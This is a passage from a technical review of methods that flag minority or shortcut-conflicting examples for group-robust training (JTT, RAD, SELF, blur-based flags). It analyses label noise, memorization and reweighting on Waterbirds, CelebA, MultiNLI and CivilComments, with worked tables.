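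| Type of example | Flagged | Share of training data | Share of weight after upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, correct label | no | 85.5% | 23.4% |
| Consistent, wrong label | yes | 9.5% | 51.9% |
| Conflicting, correct label | yes | 4.5% | 24.6% |
| Conflicting, wrong label | no | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Upweighting the flagged examples by a factor of 20 raises the mislabeled examples' share of the training weight from 10% to about 52%. A factor of 100, which Liu and colleagues chose for Waterbirds, would raise it to 64%. If only 1% of examples were mislabeled, a factor of 20 would still raise their share to 9%.

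The damage is worse than an evenly spread noise rate of 52% would suggest, because the wrong labels are systematic. Out of every 100 landbirds on land, 90 have the right label and count once, while 10 have the wrong label and count 20 times. For these birds, the label "waterbird" therefore has a total weight of 200, against 90 for "landbird". A final model that could recognize both bird and background, and that minimized the weighted loss without memorizing individual images, would classify landbirds on land as waterbirds. It would classify only the minority groups correctly.

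This reversal happens when λ_up exceeds (1 − n)/n, which is 9 at a noise rate of 10%. Giving correctly labeled conflicting examples as much total weight as correctly labeled consistent ones requires λ_up = (1 − a)/a, which is 19 when a = 5%. The reversal threshold is lower than this balancing value exactly when n exceeds a, which is also when purity falls below one half. Someone who tunes λ_up on clean validation data would probably notice the reversal and choose a smaller value, but the minority would then remain underweighted.

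### Where real models depart from the idealization

Most of these assumptions fail in practice. Real models learn something about the birds as well as the background, and they eventually memorize individual images, so the flagged set changes during training. They also misclassify awkward or ambiguous photographs, which would lower purity further. Annotators' mistakes are rarely symmetric, since people confuse similar species more often than dissimilar ones. Some shortcuts, such as gender in CelebA, favor the same class whichever value they take.

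It may seem that an identification model that knew more about birds would produce a purer set. A theorem by Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, suggests the opposite for flags based on error. Their examples consist of many independent yes-or-no features, each of which is more common in one class than in the other. A linear model learns from labels with a symmetric noise rate n, and the theorem concerns the fraction θ of examples on which its error is largest:

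$$P(\text{mislabeled} \mid \text{error in the top } \theta) \;\ge\; \min\!\left(1, \frac{n}{\theta}\right) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here d is the number of features and C doesn't depend on d, so the last term vanishes as d grows. At a noise rate of 10%, nearly all of the top 5% and about half of the top 20% would be mislabeled.

This happens because, with enough weak clues, the linear model predicts the true class almost every time, even when some clues mislead, so nearly all its errors come from wrong labels. The background-only model's error set is 32% pure at a = 5% and n = 10%, but the error set of a model that has fully learned the classes without memorizing the wrong labels would have a purity near zero. More training on the core feature thus turns an error-based flag into a detector of wrong labels, which helps explain why methods such as JTT need to stop training the identification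 model early.

Oh and colleagues prove a more hopeful result about entropy, which measures how undecided the model is between the classes. In the same linear setting, the examples with the highest entropy are very likely to have features that give little support to their true class. In the theorem, these represent the examples that a shortcut can't classify. Entropy depends only on the prediction, not the recorded label, so selecting by it doesn't favor wrong labels.

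However, entropy wouldn't help with the background-only model, whose predictions are equally confident for every bird on land, whether or not the bird belongs there. Entropy can help only if the model has learned enough about the bird for the bird and the background to support different predictions. Oh and colleagues warn that large networks memorize wrong labels and tend to be overconfident, so their entropy may not behave as the theorem requires.

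### Margins at the start of training

Most identification models have learned more than the shortcut but have not fully learned the classes. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (June 2026) analyze how such a model starts to learn. They use the neural tangent kernel, a theory of extremely wide networks in which a fixed measure of similarity, the kernel, determines how much training on one example changes the prediction for another. They assume that separate parts of the network handle the core feature and the shortcut. In the simplest version, similarity depends only on whether two examples share a class, with strength β_c, and whether they share a shortcut value, with strength β_s.

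Before training, the network favors neither class on average, so every example pushes equally hard toward its own label. In the core part of the network, all these pushes agree. In the shortcut part, the conflicting examples push against the consistent ones and cancel some of their effect, which leaves a factor of 1 − 2a. The margins of correctly labeled examples therefore start to change at these speeds:

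$$\text{consistent: } \frac{\beta_c + \beta_s(1-2a)}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{conflicting: } \frac{\beta_c - \beta_s(1-2a)}{2}$$

If β_s(1 − 2a) is greater than β_c, the margins of conflicting examples fall at first while those of consistent examples rise. Fazla and Hashemi prove that, for some time after training starts, the loss is below log 2 (the loss of a fifty-fifty guess) for every consistent example and above it for every conflicting one. They calculate this loss from the margin averaged over random starting weights. The assumption behind early flags therefore requires the shortcut to be strong and common enough to outweigh the class itself, a condition the inequality makes precise.

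They also calculate whether the change in the margins speeds up or slows down. Majority margins always decelerate, meaning they rise less and less steeply. Minority margins can accelerate or decelerate, depending on the strengths and on a. This part of the analysis holds only at the very start of training and relies on a linear approximation.

"Accelerate" here refers to the curvature of the margin, not its direction. The formulas imply that whenever minority margins fall at first, their curvature is positive, so the fall slows down. In the simplest version of the model, minority margins can decelerate only if they rise from the start, and then the loss wouldn't identify the minority.

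Fazla and Hashemi don't include wrong labels, but it is easy to add them. Flipping an example's recorded label reverses the sign of its margin, while the network's prediction barely changes. For β_c = 1, β_s = 2 and a = 5%, and with only a few wrong labels, the margins of the recorded labels behave like this:

| Type of example | Initial speed of margin | Initial curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent, correct label | +1.4 | −1.00 |
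| Conflicting, correct label | −0.4 | +0.35 |
| Consistent, wrong label | −1.4 | +1.00 |
| Conflicting, wrong label | +0.4 | −0.35 |

A higher rate of symmetric noise multiplies every entry by 1 − 2n, which leaves the order unchanged. The mislabeled consistent examples have the fastest-falling margins, so any loss cutoff low enough to flag the minority examples also flags the mislabeled ones. The curvature is positive for both groups, so its sign doesn't separate them either.

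Their initial speeds differ by exactly β_c. When β_c is zero, the model has no information about the core feature and the two types coincide, as they do for the background-only model. When β_c is above zero, one could in principle flag examples with a moderately high loss and leave out those with the highest.

That would be hard to do with real photographs, because examples of the same type don't all behave alike. In a second version of the analysis, Fazla and Hashemi give every example its own core and shortcut strengths. An easily recognized waterbird in front of a faint forest can have a margin that rises from the start, so an early flag would miss it. If the bird is hard to see and the forest is obvious, the margin falls almost as fast as that of a mislabeled landbird in the same forest.

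Another limit of the analysis is that the network cannot memorize individual images, because examples influence each other only through class and shortcut. Fazla and Hashemi argue that the shortcut dominates loss-based scores, including the area under the margin, throughout training, but their theorem covers only the early period. Forgetting counts and long-run averages also depend on what happens once the network starts memorizing.

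### Separate scores for the shortcut and the class

Because a single loss mixes the difficulty of the background with that of the bird, Fazla and Hashemi calculate two scores, one from each of two networks:

1. They train a shortcut network for a tenth of the usual number of epochs. After each epoch, they give more weight to the examples with the lowest loss, which strengthens the network's reliance on the shortcut.
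2. They freeze this network and train a core network, adding the logarithm of the shortcut network's predicted probabilities to the core network's outputs. The core network then mostly has to learn what the shortcut doesn't already predict.
3. They average each example's loss over the epochs of each run. The first average is meant to measure the difficulty of the shortcut, and the second the difficulty of the class.
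4. They cluster the examples into a group with high shortcut loss and a group with low shortcut loss, and build a small training set. They draw from the high-loss group first and use the core score only to choose among the remaining examples.

An ordinary class-balanced ERM model then trains on the selected examples. With 10% of the Waterbirds training data, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for the same kind of model trained on all the data, but average accuracy dropped from 98.0% to 92.8%. Worst-group accuracy also rose on the three other image datasets tested. It went from 56.6% to 83.4% on a version of Colored MNIST, from 66.0% to 84.3% on UrbanCars-B (city and country cars, mostly on matching backgrounds in the training set), and from 73.2% to 79.4% on MetaShift (cats and dogs indoors and outdoors). The method used no group labels, even for validation.

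A single score can be unreliable. In one comparison, they selected the 10% of examples with the highest EL2N score, which is the distance between a model's predicted probabilities and the recorded label early in training. Worst-group accuracy was 88.1% on Waterbirds but only 28.5% on UrbanCars-B, where a random 10% gave 51.1%. Exactly 5% of the UrbanCars-B training images conflict with the shortcut, almost the same share as in Waterbirds, so the conflicting share alone can't explain the difference. In the theory's simplest version, the only other possible explanation is the strengths β_c and β_s, which nobody has measured for these datasets.

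The shortcut network isn't a pure background classifier either. Fazla and Hashemi compared its scores on Waterbirds with those of models trained on only the backgrounds or only the birds. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional, was 0.82 for the backgrounds and 0.57 for the birds. Losses are never negative, which raises any such similarity, so 0.57 may overstate how much the network has learned about birds.

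The order of selection would be a problem if labels were noisy. With a = 5%, n = 10% and an ideal shortcut network, the high-loss group would contain 14% of the data, more than the 10% that the method selects. The entire new training set would then be a random sample from that group, and 68% of its labels would be wrong. The core score could help find those labels, but the method doesn't use it for examples in the high-loss group. Fazla and Hashemi report no experiments with added label noise.

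### Errors in the group annotations

A flagged set is a guess at group membership, and that guess can be wrong even when all the class labels are correct. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of this case in which every background is annotated, but each annotation is wrong with probability p. The paper compares two ways to balance the groups. Downsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest, while upweighting keeps all the data but weights each group by the inverse of its apparent size.

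The theorem concerns a linear classifier trained on fixed image features with squared loss and unlimited data. The four groups have different means but the same symmetric spread around them. The two classes are equally common, and so are the two minority groups. The difference between the classes is the same on both backgrounds and, after adjusting for the spread, at right angles to the difference between the backgrounds. Under these conditions, downsampling and upweighting have identical worst-group accuracy. This accuracy declines smoothly as p rises and matches ERM's at p = 50%, where the annotations are no better than coin flips. ERM's accuracy doesn't depend on p because ERM never uses the annotations.

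The decline comes from majority examples that the annotations place in the minority. If a is the true conflicting share, the apparent share is a_p = (1 − p)a + p(1 − a). After balancing, the true conflicting share, which should be one half, is only:

$$\frac{(1-p)\,a}{2a_p} + \frac{p\,a}{2(1-a_p)}$$

With a = 5%, it falls from 50% to 25% at an annotation error rate of 5%, and to 16% at an error rate of 10%. At an error rate of 50%, it is back at the original 5%.

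The ratio (1 − p)a / a_p in the first term is the purity formula with p in place of n, so annotation errors and label errors contaminate the apparent minority at the same rate. An annotation error adds a correctly labeled majority bird, which is harmless but takes up weight, while a label error adds a mislabeled bird. In the theorem, annotation noise can therefore at worst reduce these methods to ERM's performance, whereas label noise can make a reweighted model perform worse than ERM. Oh and colleagues observed that 10% label noise impaired loss-based methods on Waterbirds and CelebA.

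Stromberg and colleagues propose Regularized Annotation of Domains (RAD) to avoid annotations altogether. RAD first trains a linear classifier on the image features with a strong ℓ1 penalty, which adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the loss and forces most of them to zero. The classifier can then use only a few features, and Stromberg and colleagues argue that on imbalanced data these will mostly be shortcuts. RAD marks as the minority the examples that this classifier gets wrong, then trains a second linear classifier on all the data with extra weight on the marked examples. Like JTT, RAD uses the first model's errors, but it limits that model with a penalty instead of early stopping.

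When Stromberg and colleagues replaced the ℓ1 penalty in the identification model with the more common ℓ2 penalty, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero, worst-group accuracy on real data fell from 83.5% to 68.4% for CelebA and from 81.6% to 51.2% for CivilComments. On Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, it changed by less than half a percentage point.

On CelebA and MultiNLI, RAD also outperformed the methods that used annotations once 10% of the annotations were wrong. On Waterbirds, annotation noise had almost no effect on any method. The second stage used half of the validation set, where backgrounds are balanced within each class, so there was no imbalance for the annotations to correct. This balance also meant that the identification model would gain little by relying on the background, so RAD's 92.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is weak evidence that its errors can be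 used to find minority examples.

RAD is immune to annotation noise because it doesn't use the annotations, but it does use the class labels. A landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" would enter its error set along with the true waterbirds on land, and the second classifier would give both the same extra weight. Stromberg and colleagues leave wrong class labels to future work and suggest that both stages would need a loss function that tolerates them, or an entirely different approach.

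## Flagged sets checked against known groups

The benchmark datasets have group labels, so researchers can flag examples without using the labels and then use them to check which groups the flagged examples came from. Liu and colleagues did this for the error sets of Just Train Twice (JTT). They defined the worst group as the one on which an ERM model had the lowest test accuracy. They then measured recall, the share of that group's examples that were in the error set, and precision, the share of the error set that came from that group. The last column is calculated from these figures and the group sizes.

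| Dataset | Worst group | Share of training data | Recall | Precision | Size of error set (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% | 257 (5% of the data) |
| CelebA | blond men | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | 14,000 (9%) |
| MultiNLI | "neither" pairs with a negation | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% | 61,000 (30%) |
| CivilComments | toxic comments that mention Christians | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | 30,000 (11%) |

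The error sets contain most of the worst group on every dataset, and that group is 2 to 16 times as common in them as in the training data. Still, most flagged examples come from other groups. On Waterbirds, where the worst group is waterbirds on land, four in five flagged images are from other groups, as are 98% of the flagged pairs on MultiNLI.

### What else is in the error sets

Liu and colleagues also report the enrichment of every group, so the number of flagged examples in each can be estimated. The Waterbirds counts below are calculated from rounded figures and could be off by one or two.

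| Group | Enrichment | Flagged (calculated) | Share of the group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 15.92 | 49 of 56 | 87.5% |
| Landbirds on water | 6.97 | 69 of 184 | 37.5% |
| Waterbirds on water | 2.40 | 136 of 1,057 | 12.9% |
| Landbirds on land | 0.02 | 4 of 3,498 | 0.1% |

Just over half of the flagged images are waterbirds on water, for which the background suggests the right label. A model that used only the background would classify all of these correctly and get every landbird on water wrong, but most landbirds on water are missing from this error set.

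The same pattern is stronger in CelebA. About 10,600 of the 14,000 flagged faces, roughly three quarters, are blond women, for whom the shortcut holds. Another 1,300 are blond men and 1,800 are non-blond men. Liu and colleagues count non-blond women as a minority group, but only a few dozen of the more than 71,000 are flagged.

Liu and colleagues suggest that rare classes cause these extra errors. Only 23% of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds, and 15% of the CelebA images show blond people. A model that has not learned much yet can lower its average loss by predicting the common class more often, and it then makes errors on the rare class regardless of background or gender.

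*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2023) makes this idea more precise with a theorem about a two-layer network at the start of training. The class feature's contribution to the network's output grows in proportion to the size of the class, while a background's contribution grows in proportion to the number of examples it has in one class minus the number it has in the other. Each contribution also scales with the strength of its feature.

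In Waterbirds, landbirds make up 0.77 of the data and waterbirds 0.23. The difference for land backgrounds is 0.72 of the data (3,498 minus 56 images), and for water backgrounds it is 0.18. If the background feature is twice as strong as the bird feature, the margins of the four groups start to grow at these relative speeds:

| Group | From the bird | From the background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
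| Waterbirds on land | +0.23 | −1.44 | −1.20 |
| Landbirds on water | +0.77 | −0.36 | +0.40 |
| Waterbirds on water | +0.23 | +0.36 | +0.60 |
| Landbirds on land | +0.77 | +1.44 | +2.20 |

This order, from slowest to fastest, matches the order of the enrichments. The factor of two is an assumption, and if it were below about 1.5, the two middle groups would swap places. The theorem covers only the earliest training steps, whereas Liu and colleagues took their Waterbirds error set after 60 epochs at a very low learning rate with strong regularization. Still, it shows how class size and background can both slow learning on a group, and why one minority group may be easier to flag than the other.

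The error set is more precise than a rule that uses only the class label and flags every example of the rare class. On Waterbirds, that rule would catch all 56 waterbirds on land with a precision of 5.0%, and the error set is almost four times as precise. On CelebA, the rule's precision for blond men would be 5.7%, compared with 9.4% for the error set.

On CivilComments, the error set adds almost nothing to the toxicity label. Its precision for the worst group is 7.8%, and flagging every toxic comment would give about 8%. All eight groups of toxic comments have enrichments between 8.48 and 8.58, close to the 8.8 they would have if the set contained every toxic comment and nothing else. The identification model apparently classified nearly every comment as non-toxic. Non-toxic comments that mention a demographic identity are the usual example of where the shortcut of treating such mentions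 as toxic fails, but their enrichments are only 0.03 to 0.09, so the set leaves out almost all of them.

MultiNLI needs another explanation because its three classes are the same size. Its error set contains 30% of the training pairs, although Liu and colleagues' ERM model gets only 18% of test pairs wrong, so the identification model had probably not learned much of the task yet. About 4% of the flagged pairs contain a negation, compared with 7% of the training data. A set this large can enrich a group at most about 3.4 times, even if it contains the whole group.

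### Why low precision can still be useful

Worst-group precision understates how many flagged examples are useful. On Waterbirds, it counts landbirds on water as mistakes, even though they also conflict with the shortcut. Counting both minority groups raises precision from 19% to 46%.

The waterbirds on water may help as well. Upweighting the error set by JTT's factor of 100 changes how well each background predicts the label in the second training run. The table shows the calculated effect for the error set and for a hypothetical set that contains only the 118 flagged minority images.

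| Training weights | Landbirds' share of land backgrounds | Waterbirds' share of water backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 98% | 85% |
| Actual error set, upweighted 100 times | 44% | 67% |
| Only its minority images, upweighted 100 times | 42% | 13% |

With the actual error set, neither background predicts the label well. With the purer set, landbirds would hold 87% of the weight on water backgrounds, so the model could learn the opposite shortcut and associate water with landbirds. The waterbirds on water in the actual error set prevent this, and JTT's worst-group accuracy dropped when Liu and colleagues removed them. A smaller upweighting factor might also have prevented the opposite shortcut, so this result doesn't show that impure sets are better in general.

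### What group labels can't reveal

Group labels can't show how many flagged examples are mislabeled, because groups are defined using the recorded label. For example, a meadowlark in a forest that is mislabeled "waterbird" is grouped with waterbirds on land. If the identification model flags it, it counts as a correct detection in both precision and recall.

So the 46% is an upper limit on purity, which counts only correctly labeled examples. The true figure could be much lower, because the group labels place some mislabeled examples in the minority, and a model that relies on backgrounds flags exactly those examples. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) mentions the wrong labels in Waterbirds but keeps the original version so that its results are comparable with earlier ones. That is reasonable for comparing methods,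 but it means that the usual checks don't establish the true purity.

The annotated attribute may also differ from the shortcut a model uses. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) evaluates GIC, a method that infers group membership, against the true groups. GIC finds more than 60% of the minority examples on every dataset and more than 80% on CelebA, CivilComments and a version of Colored MNIST. Of the CelebA faces it puts in the wrong group, 91.7% are women with short hair misclassified as men, and the rest are men with long hair misclassified as women. These are errors when judged by the annotated gender, but if a classifier's shortcut is partly hair length, a blond woman with short hair may conflict with it just as a blond man does, and flagging her would be right.

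### How memorization empties the error set

The contents of an error set also depend on when training stops. Liu and colleagues trained the identification model on Waterbirds for 20 to 100 epochs. The final model's worst-group accuracy was high when this run lasted 40 to 60 epochs and lower when it was shorter or longer. They attribute the lower accuracy to less informative error sets. Li and colleagues found a similar decline with longer training. Without the extra variables of their method, BAM, worst-group accuracy was 82.2% when the first stage lasted 80 epochs, 75.2% at 100 and 68.9% at 120. With the variables at a high setting, it stayed between 88.5% and 88.8%. Neither team tracked which images left the error set, so the evidence about its contents is indirect.

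Research on memorization explains what probably happens. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, use the word for a model that predicts atypical training examples accurately but does not reach the same accuracy on similar test examples. They compared the two accuracies for a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds:

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training errors (calculated) |
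|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% | 93 |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% | 96 |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% | 17 |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% | 25 |

The gap is 12 or 13 percentage points for the minority groups and less than 1.5 for the majority groups. The network has therefore fitted some minority training images in a way that doesn't generalize to new ones.

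You et al. then looked for the responsible parts of the network. They ranked its channels (groups of weights that each produce one feature map) by the size of their weights or of their loss gradients, and set the top one, two or three to zero. This changed training accuracy by up to 12.0 points on a minority group, compared with at most 2.2 points on a majority group. Adding random noise to the same channels, or replacing their weights with random values, also affected the minority groups more. Test accuracy on the minority groups stayed relatively stable, which suggests these channels had stored particular training images rather than a general way to recognize the birds.

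Part of this result may have a simpler explanation. A network that classifies only half of a group correctly probably has many images of that group near its decision boundary, and almost any disturbance would flip more of those images than ones it classifies confidently. The stable test accuracy counts against this explanation, because test images of the same groups should be near the boundary too. The evidence that minority images are memorized seems strong, and somewhat stronger than the evidence that a few channels do most of the memorizing.

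Other work also finds that models memorize minority-group examples. *FairDropout* (2025) reports a large gap between training and test accuracy on the smallest group in CelebA. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that examples in the most affected minority group of Waterbirds are up to about 10 times as vulnerable to privacy attacks as those in other groups, with a similar disparity on CelebA. These attacks tend to work best on examples that a model has memorized.

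A model can still be biased when it makes no training errors on minority groups. The models in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) often had perfect training accuracy on these groups, but their worst-group accuracy on new data was below 10% in several cases. An error set from such a model would contain no minority examples.

The errors in You and colleagues' table form another error set, with 231 images, 49% of them from minority groups. The set is close to JTT's in size and precision, but it contains only 17 waterbirds on land, compared with 49 in JTT's. It also has few waterbirds on water, so the rare class makes up little of the set. You and colleagues used a different optimizer and weaker regularization, and chose the checkpoint with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. Error sets from the same dataset and kind of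 network can thus contain largely different images.

### Selecting again at every step

CVaR DRO trains on the fraction α of examples with the highest current losses. As the model improves on those examples, their losses fall and others replace them, so the method doesn't require choosing a single stopping point.

Liu and colleagues recorded which examples CVaR DRO selected during training. On Waterbirds, where α = 0.2 worked best, the share of waterbirds on land that it selected varied widely and was at times as low as 20%, while JTT's fixed set contained 87.5% of them. They reported a precision of 1% to 10% for this group, compared with 19% for JTT. The upper figure is puzzling, because α = 0.2 selects a fifth of the training set, or 959 images, and all 56 waterbirds on land would be only 5.8% of that. A set almost four times as large as JTT's could not have matched its precision anyway,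 so the unstable recall is better evidence of a problem than the low precision.

The comparison is cleaner on CelebA, where the best α, 0.00852, selects about as many faces as there are blond men. CVaR DRO selected 13% of the blond men, and because the set and the group are about the same size, its precision must also have been about 13%. That is slightly better than JTT's precision of 9.4%, but JTT selected almost 95% of the blond men. On MultiNLI, with α = 0.5, the selected half contained steadily fewer worst-group examples as training went on.

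Liu and colleagues tested whether repeated selection itself does harm by changing JTT to recalculate its error set from the final model every K epochs, retuning the other settings for each K. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1% for K = 10, 72.1% for K = 20, 86.8% for K = 30 and 88.6% for K = 50, compared with 86.7% for the usual fixed set. Frequent updates lowered accuracy, but updating every 30 or 50 epochs did not and may have helped slightly. A likely reason is that a model trained on upweighted minority images soon stops getting them wrong, so its new errors come from other groups.

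### Flags from converged models

If minority examples drop out of late error sets because the network has memorized them, we could flag examples that show signs of memorization instead of those the network misclassifies. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) tried this by training a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds until it converged, blurring every training image by a fixed amount and flagging those whose predicted class changed. The idea is that the blur should change a prediction if the network has memorized that one image, but not if it relies on a rule shared by thousands of images.

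The blur flagged about 70% of each minority group. In the majority groups, it flagged 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. The table compares this result with the two error sets. Most of the counts are calculated from published percentages.

| | JTT error set | Errors of You and colleagues' model | Changed by blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 257 | 231 | 462 |
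| Waterbirds on land | 49 | 17 | 39 |
| Landbirds on water | 69 | 96 | 130 |
| Waterbirds on water | 136 | 25 | 37 |
| Landbirds on land | 4 | 93 | 255 |
| Minority share of flagged images | 46% | 49% | 37% |
| Share of the 240 minority images flagged | 49% | 47% | 70% |

Blurring identifies more of the minority group than either error set, with somewhat lower precision, and doesn't require choosing a stopping epoch. But Kumar tested only one dataset, with one random seed and one amount of blur. His explanation is also uncertain. Blurring removes fine detail, which may include the features that identify the bird, but leaves the coarse colors of the background. A network that recognized a gull in a forest by its bill, without memorizing the photograph, might also change its prediction once the bill was blurred.

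Kumar argues that false positives matter little because they only give extra weight to majority images. This is true for correctly labeled images, but a network also has to memorize wrong labels, so the blur should flag many mislabeled images. Most of those would have minority-group labels.

### Flags on held-out data

Another way around memorization is to flag held-out examples, as LaBonte and colleagues do in SELF (selective last-layer finetuning). They set aside half of the validation set, select a small number of examples from it and use those to adjust the last layer of the trained network. Some versions select the examples with the highest loss, under either the fully trained model or one stopped early. Others select the examples on which the fully trained model disagrees most with either an early-stopped version or a copy with random last-layer units switched off (dropout). The table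 shows what percentage of each selected set came from the worst groups.

| Selection rule | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all held-out data) | 50 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| High loss, full model | 45 | 25 | 51 | 4 |
| High loss, early-stopped model | 45 | 7 | 37 | 20 |
| Disagreement with dropout copy | 55 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| Disagreement with early-stopped model | 67 | 2 | 24 | 4 |

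The worst groups are the two minority groups in Waterbirds; blond men in CelebA; toxic comments that mention an identity in CivilComments; and the two non-contradiction groups with a negation in MultiNLI. On CelebA and CivilComments, the fully trained model finds more of the worst group than the early-stopped one, so flagging late in training isn't a disadvantage when the model hasn't trained on the examples. On Waterbirds, selecting by loss finds slightly fewer minority images than random selection would. The held-out backgrounds are balanced within each class, which leaves little room for improvement, but a flag that tracked the shortcut closely should still have raised the share of minority images.

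JTT assumes that the worst group starts out with low accuracy and improves. LaBonte and colleagues found the opposite on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy fell as training continued. Whether two models disagree on an example doesn't depend on which one is more biased. For example, if the bird and the background each provide a clue of strength 1, one model might weight them 0.3 and 0.7 while another weights them 0.6 and 0.4. Both models give a waterbird on water a score of 1.0 because the clues agree. For a waterbird on land, the scores are −0.4 and +0.2, which have opposite signs, so the models disagree. LaBonte and colleagues prove a general version of this for two models that share the same features and give them the same total weight, when no labels are wrong.

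Like entropy, disagreement ignores the recorded label of a held-out example, so a wrong label can't cause it to be flagged. By contrast, LaBonte and colleagues describe the examples selected by high loss as the most difficult or noisiest. A last layer trained on randomly selected examples fitted 87% to 96% of them. One trained on examples with high loss under the full model fitted 95% on Waterbirds, 25% on CelebA, 0.4% on CivilComments and 0.2% on MultiNLI. They conclude that the network can't learn these high-loss examples without changing its features.

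On CivilComments, 51% of the selected comments belonged to the worst group. This is one of the best flagged sets in the table by the group labels, yet the last layer fit hardly any of it. That would happen if the toxicity labels were wrong or disputable, or if the network's features didn't capture what makes the toxic comments toxic. But LaBonte and colleagues report the fit for the settings with the best worst-group validation accuracy, and those settings could include a very low learning rate. Such a rate would barely change the last layer and leave the fit near zero, because the model gets nearly all of these comments wrong to begin with. Telling these explanations apart requires reading the comments.

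## Retraining experiments on the flagged set

Another way to judge a flagged set is to retrain on it and see how well the model does on the minority groups. Liu and colleagues did this for JTT and compared it with four other methods. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The group DRO figures for the first three datasets come from Sagawa and colleagues.

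| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO (uses training group labels) | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closes 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO, and its average accuracy is about 4 points below ERM's. It closes 48% of the gap on MultiNLI and 95% on CivilComments. The CivilComments result probably has little to do with finding groups, because the error set is almost identical to the set of toxic comments. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels alone does about as well as group DRO on that dataset.

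The size of JTT's advantage also depends on how thoroughly each team tuned ERM. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues tried three combinations of learning rate and regularization for ERM. JTT had the same three, plus a choice of T and of the upweighting factor. Idrissi and colleagues gave every method 50 random combinations of settings and also tested class reweighting, which samples each class equally often and needs no identification model:

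| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| JTT | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Class reweighting | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |

In this comparison, JTT clearly beats ERM only on CivilComments. Class reweighting is ahead of JTT on three datasets and 0.3 points behind on the fourth. However, the search may have been unfair to JTT, which has more settings to tune. On Waterbirds, 50 combinations can cover almost half of the 105 possible for ERM, but less than 3% of the 1,890 for JTT. JTT's true advantage over a well-tuned ERM model on Waterbirds is probably between zero and the original 14 points, and these two searches can't narrow that range much further.

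### Changing what the error set contains

Liu and colleagues altered the Waterbirds error set and retrained. Removing the flagged waterbirds on water lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every flagged image with a random image from the same group left worst-group accuracy at 86%. They conclude that the number of flagged images from each group matters, but not which images they are. Accuracy fell to 77.1% when they recomputed the set every 10 epochs, which fits this conclusion because recomputing can change the mix of groups.

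Another of their Waterbirds experiments seems to contradict this conclusion. When they replaced only the shortcut-consistent images in the error set with random shortcut-consistent images, worst-group accuracy fell significantly. They took this as a sign that the particular images do matter.

The way the replacements were drawn probably explains this. In the first experiment, a waterbird on water could only be replaced by another waterbird on water. In the second, the replacements came from a pool of both majority groups, and 77% of that pool is landbirds on land. The error set has about 136 waterbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land. Replacing these 140 examples with a random draw from the pool would give about 32 waterbirds on water and 108 landbirds on land.

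The next table shows how each change affects the weights in the second training run, calculated from the group sizes and JTT's upweighting factor of 100. The last column gives the measured accuracy, or Liu and colleagues' description of it.

| Error set | Landbirds' share of land backgrounds | Waterbirds' share of water backgrounds | Landbirds' share of all weight | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
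| Original | 44% | 67% | 36% | 86.7% |
| Every image swapped within its group | 44% | 67% | 36% | 86% |
| Conflicting images redrawn from both minority groups | 58% | 61% | 43% | slightly lower |
| Consistent images redrawn from both majority groups | 74% | 38% | 70% | significantly lower |
| Both kinds redrawn | 84% | 32% | 77% | low |
| Waterbirds on water removed | 44% | 13% | 65% | 80.7% |
| Random images from the whole training set | 98% | 85% | 77% | low |

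Only the swap within groups keeps the original weights and leaves accuracy almost unchanged. Redrawing the conflicting images changes the weights a little and lowers accuracy slightly. Redrawing the consistent images changes the training set from mostly waterbirds to mostly landbirds. Liu and colleagues mention label balance as a possible cause. The two experiments are therefore compatible if accuracy depends on the mix of groups.

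The swap also provides some evidence that not many of the flagged images are mislabeled or unusually hard, since replacing them with random images from the same groups didn't improve accuracy. But it provides little evidence about waterbirds on land, because 49 of the 56 are already in the error set. Unless the random draw repeated images, at least 42 of those 49 would have stayed.

### A perfect flag can do worse

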